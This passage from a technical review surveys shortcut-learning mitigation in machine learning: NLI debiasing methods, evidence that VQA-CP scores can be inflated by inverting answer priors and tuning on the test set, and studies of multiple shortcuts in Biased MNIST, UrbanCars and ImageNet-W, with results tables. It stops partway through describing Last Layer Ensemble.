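These methods have settings that strongly affect the result, such as the length of the first training run and the extra weight given to the examples it got wrong. Choosing them by average accuracy on ordinary validation data favours models that keep the shortcut, because the shortcut helps on that data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, which require someone to know the shortcut.

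The table shows how much this matters for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

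When also tuned for the worst group, ordinary training reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Without group labels for tuning, both methods scored below these figures.

Few labels are needed. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% with a validation set of only 119 images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. The hard part is knowing which groups to label. A later proof, covered below, shows that no method can identify a shortcut from data without extra information of this kind.

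Utama and colleagues tuned their method without challenge sets. They chose a weak learner that was right on 60–70% of the training examples it hadn't seen and more than 90% confident in over 90% of its predictions. They didn't have to name a particular shortcut to apply this rule, but they did have to guess how accurate a model that relies on shortcuts should be.

### Later refinements

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, tried to make the weak learner better at finding shortcuts. They argue that training it on all three NLI labels at once makes the labels compete, since lowering the probability of one raises the others. So they trained a small yes-or-no classifier, called a "bias expert", for each label. Each expert gives more weight to examples of its own label that an ordinary weak learner finds easy, and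 to examples of the other labels that that learner finds hard. The experts' combined scores then serve as *b* in a product of experts. The full method scored 72.6% on HANS, compared with 67.9% without the separate classifiers and the extra weighting.

Korakakis and Vlachos (2023), in *Improving the robustness of NLI models with minimax training*, let the weights change throughout training. A small auxiliary network *g* sets a weight for each example and tries to make the main model's total loss as large as possible, while the main model tries to make it small:

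min_θ max_φ Σ_i g_φ(x_i, y_i) ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

θ and φ are the parameters of the main model *f* and the auxiliary network. The main model first trains normally for three passes, so that it picks up the shortcuts and has high losses on the exceptions. Korakakis and Vlachos also add 1 to every weight, so that easy examples always count. When they removed this constant, MNLI accuracy fell from 83.6% to 80.1% and HANS accuracy from 72.8% to 69.9%. The easy examples had evidently been teaching the model something useful on both tests.

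Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, keep every example at full weight. They use a weak learner only to divide the training set into majority examples, which it gets right, and minority examples, which it gets wrong. During training, they mix the internal representation of each majority example with that of a random minority example that has the same label:

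z_i = (1 − λ) f(x_i) + λ f(x_j)

Here *f* turns an input into its representation, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The mixing dilutes features that are common only in majority examples.

The table shows each method's scores before and after debiasing BERT. The baselines for the Symmetric test set differ, so only the gains are comparable.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
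|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias experts | 84.5 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 72.6 | 85.6 → 85.6 | 63.1 → 68.1 | 91.0 → 86.8 | 33.5 → 58.1 |
| Minimax training | 84.4 → 83.6 | 62.6 → 72.8 | 85.7 → 85.4 | 55.1 → 62.5 | 90.8 → 87.9 | 36.0 → 53.7 |
| InterpoLated Learning | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 88.4 → 87.8 | 55.9 → 68.7 | 90.2 → 89.8 | 33.8 → 56.9 |

InterpoLated Learning loses the least on MNLI and QQP and gains the most on HANS and Symmetric. It is also much less sensitive to the choice of weak learner. Its HANS score stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% with weak learners ranging from a tiny BERT to BERT-large.

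Tuning remains a concern. Jeon and colleagues used a different weighting strength for each task, and they acknowledge that most challenge sets have no validation data for choosing it. Korakakis and colleagues compared four ways of drawing λ on MNLI and HANS. The one they chose did much better than the other three, so knowledge of the overlap shortcut may have influenced that choice too.

Korakakis and colleagues also reran several earlier methods and added a separate collection of stress tests for MNLI models. Just Train Twice, the TinyBERT method and minimax training all raised BERT's HANS score by 9 to 10 points, but BERT scored only 62.3% to 62.8% on the stress tests with these methods, compared with 62.9% with ordinary training. Leaving the shortcut unnamed therefore did not make the improvement more general on these tests. InterpoLated Learning scored higher, at 66.5%. On GLUE-X, a benchmark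 that tests models on data from unfamiliar sources, it raised average accuracy from 69.3% to 72.4%, while the TinyBERT method and minimax training gained less than a point.

Wrong labels are another risk, because a weak learner's errors include mislabelled examples as well as exceptions to the shortcut. After Korakakis and colleagues corrupted 5% of the training labels, minimax training scored 35.1% on MNLI and InterpoLated Learning scored 64.8%. But ordinary BERT fell from 84.9% to 41.8% in the same test, far more than so few wrong labels would normally cause, so the experiment needs repeating. InterpoLated Learning's gains on clean data persisted in larger models. In T5-3B, the largest they tried, it raised HANS accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% and PAWS accuracy from 51.2% to 65.1%.

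## Can a model score well by reversing the shortcut?

A model can do well on some challenge sets by learning to answer against the shortcut. Clark and colleagues saw a product of experts do this in a small artificial test. The same behaviour can score well on VQA-CP, the main benchmark for debiasing in visual question answering. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that random guesses weighted towards answers rare in training beat the published methods of the time on the benchmark's yes/no and number questions.

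### The Dependent test

Clark and colleagues built their Dependent test by adding two tokens to each MNLI hypothesis. The first token stands for one of the three labels, as in their Indicator test. The last token shows whether the first one is worth trusting:

- In 80% of the training examples, the last token is "0", and the first token matches the correct label 90% of the time.
- In the other 20%, the last token is "1", and the first token is random.

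The bias-only model receives only the first token, so it has to treat both kinds of example alike. The first token indicates the correct label in about 79% of training examples (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1/3). A well-calibrated bias-only model therefore gives the indicated label a probability of about 0.79 and each of the other two about 0.11.

The main model receives both tokens. Suppose that the last token is "1" and the first one happens to indicate "contradiction":

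1. The bias-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.79, although the token is random here.
2. Training minimizes the loss of the product, and this misplaced confidence makes the product worse.
3. The main model can read the first token too, so it can learn what the bias-only model will output. It lowers its own score for "contradiction" by about as much as the bias-only model raises it.
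4. The two effects cancel, and the product fits the training data. At test time the bias-only model is gone, but the main model still lowers the score.

Dividing the true probabilities by those of the bias-only model shows how strong this effect could be. If the sentences contained no other evidence, the ideal main model would give the indicated label a probability of only about 6%. Real sentences contain other evidence, and the trained model gave that label a less extreme average probability of 22.5%, where 33% would be unbiased.

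When the last token is "0", the same calculation gives the opposite result. The first token is right 90% of the time, more than the bias-only model's 79%, so the ideal main model would still give the label indicated by the first token a probability of about 55%. One model can therefore follow a shortcut on some inputs and answer against it on others.

The product's accuracy with random tokens was 71.9%, well above the 63.2% from ordinary training, so the method would seem to have worked if this were the only test. But its accuracy was 85.0% when the tokens were predictive, and the 13-point gap shows that it was still using them.

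Learned-mixin, which lets the main model adjust the bias-only model's influence on each example, avoided the problem. When the last token was "1", its gate was 0.00, which removed the bias-only model from the product and left the main model nothing to cancel. Otherwise the gate averaged 1.91, presumably because the first token is more reliable on those examples than the bias-only model's probabilities imply. With random tokens, the indicated label got an average probability of 34.5% and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 77.7% accuracy with predictive tokens. But the last token was an unusually clear signal of when the gate should be zero.

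### Why VQA-CP is easy to game

VQA-CP reuses the examples of VQA v2, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers. Its designers sorted the questions into 65 types by their first few words, grouped the examples of each type by answer, and randomly assigned the groups to training or test. An answer that is common for a question type in training therefore tends to be rare in the test set. For questions that begin with "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test set.

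A model that guesses the usual training answer for each type of question will do badly on this test. But a model can also learn from the training data which answers to avoid, especially for yes/no questions. If "yes" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" is usually right in the test set.

Learned-mixin +H, the version with the entropy penalty, raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.2% to 52.1%, but with a penalty strength tuned on the test set. Teney and colleagues found that such tuning was one of three common practices that undermined the benchmark:

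- Most methods depended on how the designers had split the data. Some used the question types directly, and others pushed down whichever answers were common for a question in training.
- Almost all methods used the test set to choose their settings or decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no official validation set.
- To measure ordinary accuracy, researchers usually retrained their method on VQA v2. Answers there are more balanced, so a method that inverts the training distribution has much less to invert, and the retrained copy can look harmless.

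Teney and colleagues tested some deliberately crude methods to show how much these practices matter. One randomly samples from the training answers for the question's type. An inverted version weights each answer by 1 divided by its training count, so if 80% of the training answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", it outputs "no" 80% of the time. A third method trains a model normally but uses its second-ranked answer at test time.

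The last method, the random-image regularizer, is closer to published ones. It pairs training questions with images from other questions and adds a penalty equal to λ times the probability the model gives the original answer. The penalty is lowest when that probability is zero rather than at chance, so it can train the model to avoid the usual answer.

The first four columns of results are for the VQA-CP test set. "Held-out training data" refers to 8,000 VQA-CP training examples that Teney and colleagues kept back to test the same trained model on ordinary data.

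| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All test questions | Held-out training data | VQA v2, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Random answers | 25.9% | 9.3% | 2.6% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 32.0% |
| Inverted random answers | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 31.8% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| Top answer discarded | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 31.8% |
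| Random images, λ = 5 | 75.1% | 24.3% | 46.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |
| Learned-mixin +H | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 52.0% | not tested | 56.4% |

Inverted guessing, which uses neither the image nor most of the question, beat learned-mixin +H by 11 points on yes/no questions and 18 on number questions. It got almost none of the "other" questions right, because they have too many possible answers for guessing to work. Replacing an ordinary model's top answer with its second choice nearly doubled its yes/no score, because the second choice is usually the opposite answer.

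Retraining makes the accuracy loss from the random-image regularizer look smaller than it is. At λ = 12, accuracy on the held-out training data fell by 10.5 points, but a copy retrained on VQA v2 lost only 2.7 points.

A model that ignored the usual answers would also lose accuracy on held-out training data, so a drop there doesn't prove reversal. The yes/no scores are better evidence because, if the two sets are about equally hard, such a model should do about equally well on both. The ordinary model scored 79.5% on held-out training data and 43.0% on the test set, so it followed the usual answers. At λ = 5 the scores were 70.7% and 75.1%, which is fairly balanced. At λ = 12 they were 64.2% and 83.9%, so the model did much better where the usual answer was wrong. Choosing λ by overall accuracy on the test set selects 12, the reversed model.

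### Did the gains come from looking at the image?

Some VQA-CP methods try to make a model use the right part of the image. HINT and SCR, both from 2019, use human attention maps or written explanations to identify the relevant regions, then train the model to rely more on them when answering. Each raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the human importance scores so that irrelevant regions counted most. In two others, they used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. All figures are averages of five runs.

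| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The model without either method scored 40.1%, so the gain was the same whichever regions a model learned to use. The versions trained on relevant regions and on wrong regions also got mostly the same questions right, with about 90% overlap.

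Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to a weaker fit to the training data, which made the models forget the usual answers. Training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. To test this, they added a term to the ordinary loss that pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

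This experiment shows that the gains did not require better use of the image, but a model can stop favouring the usual answers without reversing the shortcut. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence for reversal in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They trained a main model that received only the image, so it could not learn any shortcut from the question. Learned-mixin +H still raised its accuracy on VQA-CP from 33.2% to 43.7%, but lowered its accuracy on VQA v2 from 45.7% to 27.2%. They conclude that much of the method's gain comes from penalising the most common training answers.

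They also tried to reverse the shortcut on purpose. After each ordinary training step, they took a second step with the model's most confident answers removed from the correct labels. Adding this second step to learned-mixin +H raised VQA-CP accuracy from 52.7% to 58.1%, about as high as the best method they compared it with, but lowered VQA v2 accuracy from 56.4% to 43.3%.

Han and colleagues suspect that the entropy penalty over-corrects. Without it, learned-mixin scored 48.8% on VQA-CP and 63.3% on VQA v2. Adding it raised the VQA-CP score by about 4 points, mostly on number questions, and lowered the VQA v2 score by 7, mostly on yes/no questions. This fits how the penalty works, since it rewards a confident contribution from the bias-only model even where the shortcut is not reliable enough to justify that confidence.

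### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that occur naturally in VQA v2. They searched the training data for simple rules that combine words and objects, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. They then collected 63,298 validation examples on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer.

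An ordinary model scored 33.9% on these counterexamples. Learned-mixin +H raised this by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on the examples that at least one rule gets right. The random-image regularizer did best, gaining 0.5 points on the counterexamples and losing 0.5 on the other examples. A method that adds edited examples to learned-mixin +H had gained 19 points on VQA-CP, but here it gained 0.5 and lost 14.6. The small gains are less surprising given that most of the rules involve the image as well as the question, while these methods mainly targeted the question.

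Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, made a fairer comparison using VQA-VS, a benchmark with a separate test set for each of nine kinds of shortcut. Four kinds are based on the question (its type, a keyword, a pair of keywords, or type and keyword together), two on objects in the image, and three on combinations of question and image. The researchers split the VQA v2 data at random into training, validation and ordinary test examples. To build the test set for each shortcut, they grouped the ordinary test examples that share a feature, such as the keyword "banana", and kept those whose answers are rare in their group.

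This leaves the training data in its natural proportions. It also lets researchers choose settings on ordinary validation data and test one trained model on everything, which avoids two of the practices that Teney and colleagues criticised. Si and colleagues counted 14 of 16 earlier VQA-CP methods that used the test set to select models.

In the next table, UpDn and S-MRL are standard VQA models, and LXMERT is a newer one pretrained on a large amount of image and text data. RUBi and LPF reduce what a model learns from examples with common answers, and SSL trains the model on deliberately mismatched questions and images. The VQA-CP scores come from separate training runs, with models selected on the test set.

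| Model and method | VQA-CP | VQA-VS, question type | VQA-VS, average of nine | VQA-VS, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 41.6% | 32.4% | 46.8% | 65.2% |
| UpDn, learned-mixin +H | 52.0% | 33.4% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| UpDn, LPF | 55.7% | 28.5% | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| UpDn, SSL | 57.6% | 31.4% | 45.6% | 64.8% |
| S-MRL, ordinary training | 37.2% | 27.3% | 42.7% | 62.0% |
| S-MRL, RUBi | 48.1% | 21.8% | 38.7% | 59.1% |
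| LXMERT, ordinary training | 47.2% | 36.5% | 53.7% | 72.2% |

All four debiasing methods gained between 10 and 16 points on VQA-CP but lowered the average over the nine sets. Learned-mixin +H did worse on six sets, by up to 3.2 points, and improved on three. Its largest gain was only 0.9 points, on the question-type set, which tests the shortcut it targets. It also gained 0.3 points on the set for single objects, but 79% of the question-type examples are in that set too.

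The model rankings on VQA-CP were also misleading. LXMERT without debiasing did best on all nine VQA-VS sets, but all three debiased versions of UpDn beat it on VQA-CP.

Test-set tuning explains part of SSL's result. On average, SSL did 0.2 points better than ordinary training when Si and colleagues selected models on the nine test sets, but 1.2 points worse when they used ordinary validation data. Even the 0.2-point gain is far smaller than SSL's 16-point gain on VQA-CP, so most of the VQA-CP gain must have depended on something else, probably the inverted answers.

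### What can defenders of these methods still claim?

VQA-CP is still useful for diagnosing models trained without knowledge of the split. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal evaluation, argues that a drop in accuracy directly reveals shortcut learning, because only the pairing of questions and answers changes between training and test. That argument holds for these models, but a higher score doesn't show that a model has stopped relying on shortcuts, since it can come from inverted guessing.

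Gains on "other" questions are harder to dismiss, because a model can almost never guess the answers. Teney and colleagues recommend reporting results on these questions separately, and they list results for models trained only on them. A method called unshuffling raised test accuracy from 43.3% to 48.1% and lowered accuracy on held-out training data by only 0.8 points. Gradient supervision, which learns from pairs of similar examples with different answers, raised both accuracies by 1.4 points. Neither result looks like a reversal, although three of the paper's authors had developed both methods, and unshuffling worked best when it used the same question types that define the split.

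Some evidence also suggests that debiased models use the image more. Han and colleagues measured how often a model relied on the right region when its answer was correct, and subtracted how often it did so when its answer was wrong. The difference was 3.9 points for the ordinary model, 10.6 for learned-mixin +H and 16.4 for one version of their own method. So learned-mixin +H may have both improved the use of images and over-corrected for the usual answers.

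The tests of HINT and SCR may also have been unfair. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image features given to a model often lack the information needed to answer the question. Training a model to use the relevant region can't help much if the region's features don't show what is there. They found that such methods can be much more effective when this problem is corrected.

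Researchers still use VQA-CP, and scores have continued to rise. Peng and Wei (2025), in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*, trained a new model partly on the output probabilities of an already debiased one. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, used separate bias-only models for yes/no, counting and other questions. They also gave the counting model the image, because they found that models trained on VQA-CP overuse the answer "2" partly through their image features.

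| Method | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and Wei, UpDn | 43.2% → 89.2% | 13.4% → 55.9% | 48.3% → 51.0% | 41.5% → 62.9% |
| Zhao and Jiang, UpDn | 42.7% → 89.2% | 12.2% → 52.6% | 45.8% → 50.2% | 39.8% → 61.9% |
| Peng and Wei, LXMERT | 42.8% → 80.8% | 18.9% → 59.5% | 55.5% → 69.6% | 46.2% → 71.3% |
| Zhao and Jiang, LXMERT | 57.0% → 93.6% | 19.3% → 62.5% | 48.2% → 62.8% | 46.3% → 71.7% |

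With UpDn, most of the gain was again on yes/no and number questions, where inverted guessing alone reaches 83% and 49%. With LXMERT, both methods also gained about 14 points on "other" questions, which inverted guessing can't explain. That gain is probably the best evidence that debiasing can bring out abilities that ordinary training on VQA-CP suppresses, but pretraining may account for some of it. Dancette and colleagues had left a similar model, ViLBERT, out of their VQA-CP comparison because its pretraining included balanced datasets.

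Peng and Wei also report no loss on VQA v2, where their UpDn model scored 65.5%, compared with 63.5% for ordinary training. Zhao and Jiang report drops from 63.5% to 58.1% with UpDn and from 69.4% to 68.0% with LXMERT, and note that many papers leave such results out. These scores come from models retrained on VQA v2. Neither paper tests its VQA-CP models on held-out VQA-CP training data, where a reversal would show up.

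## What happened in images with several shortcuts?

In images with several shortcuts, methods that targeted only one usually increased the errors tied to the others. Methods that targeted all of them could avoid this if they had accurate ways to edit the images. Images suit this kind of test because researchers can assemble a picture from separate parts and change one shortcut without changing anything else, which is hard to do with sentences.

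### Seven shortcuts in Biased MNIST

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, built the Biased MNIST dataset. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and the task is to name the digit. In the training set, seven other features correlate with the digit: the background colour, the digit's colour, its position in the grid, the shapes in the other cells, the colour of those shapes, and the pattern and colour of a texture. Each feature has ten possible values, one per digit, and takes the matching value in 70% of training images. In the test set, the values are random.

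Five of the seven methods tested need the shortcut's value for every training image. These include group upweighting and Group DRO, which divide the images into groups by label and shortcut value. Group upweighting multiplies each image's loss by 1 / N_g, where N_g is the number of images in its group. Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss by keeping a weight for each group and raising it when that group's loss is high.

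The table shows accuracy averaged over groups. On Biased MNIST, the methods that need labels received them for one shortcut at a time, and their scores are averages over the seven choices of labelled shortcut. In CelebA, the only labelled shortcut is gender. Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores, which is meant to help the model learn more than the easiest features.

| Method | Uses shortcut labels? | CelebA | Biased MNIST |
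|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Group upweighting | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2% | 38.9% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% |

Upweighting and Group DRO gained 7 to 8 points on CelebA but lost 12 to 15 on Biased MNIST. Even the CelebA gain came partly at the expense of accuracy on people who weren't blond, because the upweighted model predicted "blond" more often for everyone. Its accuracy rose from 42.8% to 77.8% on blond men and from 83.3% to 95.0% on blond women, but fell by 8 to 10 points on people who weren't blond.

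Shrestha and colleagues computed a majority/minority gap for each shortcut to see which ones a model used. The gap is the accuracy on images where the shortcut points to the right digit minus the accuracy on images where it doesn't. A model that ignores the shortcut should have a gap near zero. The next table compares ordinary training with upweighting when only the background colour is labelled.

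| Shortcut | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, upweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Background colour (labelled) | 31.2 | 3.1 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 37.3 |
| Shapes in other cells | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Colour of those shapes | 29.5 | 34.5 |
| Texture pattern | 30.3 | 31.7 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 4.6 |

The same thing happened with the other labels. Excluding position, upweighting cut the labelled shortcut's gap from about 30 points to 4 on average, but 28 of the 30 gaps for hidden shortcuts grew. Group DRO left an average gap of 22 points even on the labelled shortcut.

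Position mattered little because the network was bad at representing it. When the researchers added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the position gaps rose from 2–9 points to 11–26. The shortcuts a model uses therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

A shift towards hidden shortcuts explains only part of the lost accuracy. When position was the labelled shortcut, upweighting halved accuracy to 21.4%, although the ordinary model had barely used position. Training itself probably went badly, because an image with a rare combination of digit and shortcut value gets 21 times the weight of one with the common combination, and the researchers had tuned the method with only one of the seven shortcuts labelled.

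With all seven shortcuts labelled, upweighting reached 44.0% accuracy, barely above ordinary training, and Group DRO fell to 16.6%, compared with 10% for guessing. Seven shortcuts give each digit ten million possible groups. About two thirds of the training images have at least two misleading shortcuts, and most of these are almost alone in their group. Upweighting gives them all similar weights, so it can't do much to separate them. Group DRO has a harder task, because it must find the worst group when most groups contain one image or none.

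Learning from Failure, which gives more weight to images that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, did best. It reduced the gaps for all six shortcuts that the ordinary model relied on, from an average of about 30 points to 21. But it did worse than ordinary training on CelebA, and the researchers tuned it separately for each dataset, using validation data that lacked the training correlations.

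### How UrbanCars measures a shift

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this problem after the arcade game because reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another. The task in their UrbanCars dataset is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The dataset has two shortcuts, the background and an added object. The researchers cut each car out of a photo and pasted it onto an urban background, such as an alley, or a country one, such as a forest road. They then added an object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

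In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or 20 images. In the test set, all combinations are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the images where both shortcuts mislead, so it can't show which one a model uses. Li and colleagues therefore measured three gaps, each of them a drop from in-distribution accuracy:

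- the background gap, on images where only the background is misleading
- the object gap, on images where only the object is misleading
- the combined gap, on images where both are misleading

An ordinary ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%. Its background gap was 15.3 points, its object gap 11.2 and its combined gap 69.2. When only one shortcut was wrong, the model could usually still classify the image correctly by using the other.

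### Labels for only one of the two shortcuts

Li and colleagues tested four methods that use shortcut labels: Group DRO; domain-independent training, which learns a separate output layer for each shortcut value; subsampling, which deletes images until all groups are the same size; and last-layer retraining, which balances the groups the same way but retrains only the final layer of an ordinary model.

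When given labels for both shortcuts, all four methods reduced all three gaps, but in-distribution accuracy fell to between 71% and 92%. Subsampling had the lowest accuracy because it cuts each of the eight groups to the size of the smallest, which has ten images, leaving 80 images for training.

The next table shows what happened with labels for only one shortcut. A negative gap means that accuracy was higher than in-distribution accuracy.

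| Labelled shortcut | Method | Labelled gap | Unlabelled gap | Combined gap | Average effect of unlabelled shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Ordinary training | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 | 33 |
| Background | Group DRO | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 | 40 |
| Background | Domain-independent | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 | 28 |
| Background | Subsampling | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 38 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 | 32 |
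| Object | Ordinary training | 11.0 | 15.4 | 68.8 | 37 |
| Object | Group DRO | 0.5 | 31.4 | 54.9 | 44 |
| Object | Domain-independent | −2.8 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 38 |
| Object | Subsampling | −2.5 | 60.2 | 62.4 | 64 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 8.6 | 19.1 | 64.9 | 39 |

In all eight cases, the gap shrank for the labelled shortcut and grew for the unlabelled one. But the combined gap also shrank every time, so the models did better on the hardest images.

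The gap can widen without the model relying more on the unlabelled shortcut. If a model stops using the background, a matching background no longer helps it classify images where the object is misleading, so the object gap grows. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, corrects for this. It gives the drop in accuracy when the unlabelled shortcut changes from matching to misleading, averaged over images where the labelled shortcut matches and images where it misleads.

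By this measure, Group DRO and subsampling increased the influence of the unlabelled shortcut. Domain-independent training and last-layer retraining left it about the same or reduced it, so their gaps widened mostly because the models lost the benefit of the other shortcut. The measure is rough, because a shortcut can't raise accuracy much when it is already near 100%.

Subsampling probably did worst because it discards most of the images where the unlabelled shortcut fails. With background labels only, the smallest group has 200 images, so the method keeps 800 of the 8,000. The object still matches the car in about 95% of those, which leaves around 40 exceptions instead of 400.

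*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that resetting the part of a trained classifier's internal state tied to one UrbanCars shortcut does not fully restore worst-group accuracy, because the other shortcut is still in the image.

### Methods that don't use shortcut labels

Most methods without shortcut labels also had trouble with UrbanCars. CutMix is a common form of data augmentation (training on altered copies of images). It pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

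| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.3% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

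CutMix nearly tripled the background gap. Li and colleagues suggest that mixing labels by area teaches the model to rely on whatever fills most of the image, usually the background. CutMix also lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the mistakes of a short first training run, and which shortcut it fixed here depended on the length of that run. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's answers agreed with the background on 83% of validation images and with the object on 61%, so its mistakes mostly reflected the background shortcut. After two passes, both figures were about 71%, and the method reduced the object gap but widened the background gap. With a first run of 40 to 60 passes, it had almost no effect on either gap.

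A model can therefore learn two shortcuts at different times, and its mistakes at one point in training may reveal only one of them. Adding a second biased network to Learning from Failure didn't help either. The gaps were 15.6, 12.7 and 71.2 points, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

Spectral decoupling avoided a trade-off but mainly helped with the object. Its combined gap was still 36 points.

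### A watermark in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for multiple shortcuts in ImageNet, the standard dataset of photos in 1,000 classes. They found that many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton images in the validation set have one. To test whether models use the watermark as a shortcut, they built ImageNet-W by placing a semi-transparent Chinese watermark across the centre of every validation image.

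The two main measures were the overall watermark drop, which is how much accuracy falls across all classes when the watermark is present, and the carton gap, which is how much accuracy rises on actual cartons. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points overall, falling from 76.1% to 49.4%, and gained 40 points on cartons. Models trained on far more data also used the watermark. Versions of CLIP, which learns from images and captions on the web, had carton gaps of 12 to 16 points, and the researchers found watermarked cartons in that kind of data too.

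Much of the overall drop in accuracy probably came from the watermark's text covering the picture rather than from the shortcut, since the watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" by only 7.6 points. The carton gap is a more specific measure of the shortcut, but it is noisy because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so each image changes a class's accuracy by 2 points.

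These limits matter for a model trained on stylized images, which have the textures of paintings. Geirhos and colleagues designed this training to make models rely less on texture. It raised the carton gap from 40 to 52 points but reduced the overall watermark drop from 26.7 to 17.3 points.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet | 76.1% | 60.1% |
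| Overall watermark drop | 26.7 | 17.3 |
| Carton gap | 40 | 52 |
| Rise in "carton" probability, all images | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Rise in "carton" probability, carton images | 42.5 | 50.1 |
| Background gap | 5.5 | 7.8 |

Li and colleagues say the carton gap grew because stylizing an image keeps the watermark's outline and can even make it stand out more. But the 12-point increase amounts to six images, and across all images, the watermark pushed the stylized model towards "carton" less than it pushed the ordinary one. The stylized model's overall accuracy also fell less. This is partly because it had less accuracy to lose, but it also lost a smaller share, 29% compared with 35%. The evidence that watermark reliance grew is therefore mixed. The background gap, which compares accuracy on matching and random backgrounds, did increase.

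Other ImageNet results also show weaker shifts than those on UrbanCars. Retraining only the last layer with random watermarks added to the training images reduced the overall watermark drop from 25.4 to 5.8 points. The background gap rose only from 5.2 to 5.3, and the texture gaps barely changed.

Gaps can also be misleading when a model improves. A large vision model pretrained by filling in missing parts of images reached 23.5% accuracy on stylized images, compared with 18.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy on ordinary images improved by even more, so its texture gap was wider, at 62.5 points instead of 61.4, and the study counts this as amplifying the texture shortcut. A model pretrained on 3.6 billion images showed a clearer trade-off. Its accuracy drop on art and cartoons was 19.8 points instead of 50.4, but its background gap was 10.4 instead of 5.4.

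### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues proposed a method for reducing several known shortcuts together, called Last Layer Ensemble. It needs one kind of edit for each shortcut, such as swapping the background or adding random watermarks, and works in three steps:

1. Train one shared network with several final layers. One final layer learns from the original images, and each of the others learns from images with one kind of edit.
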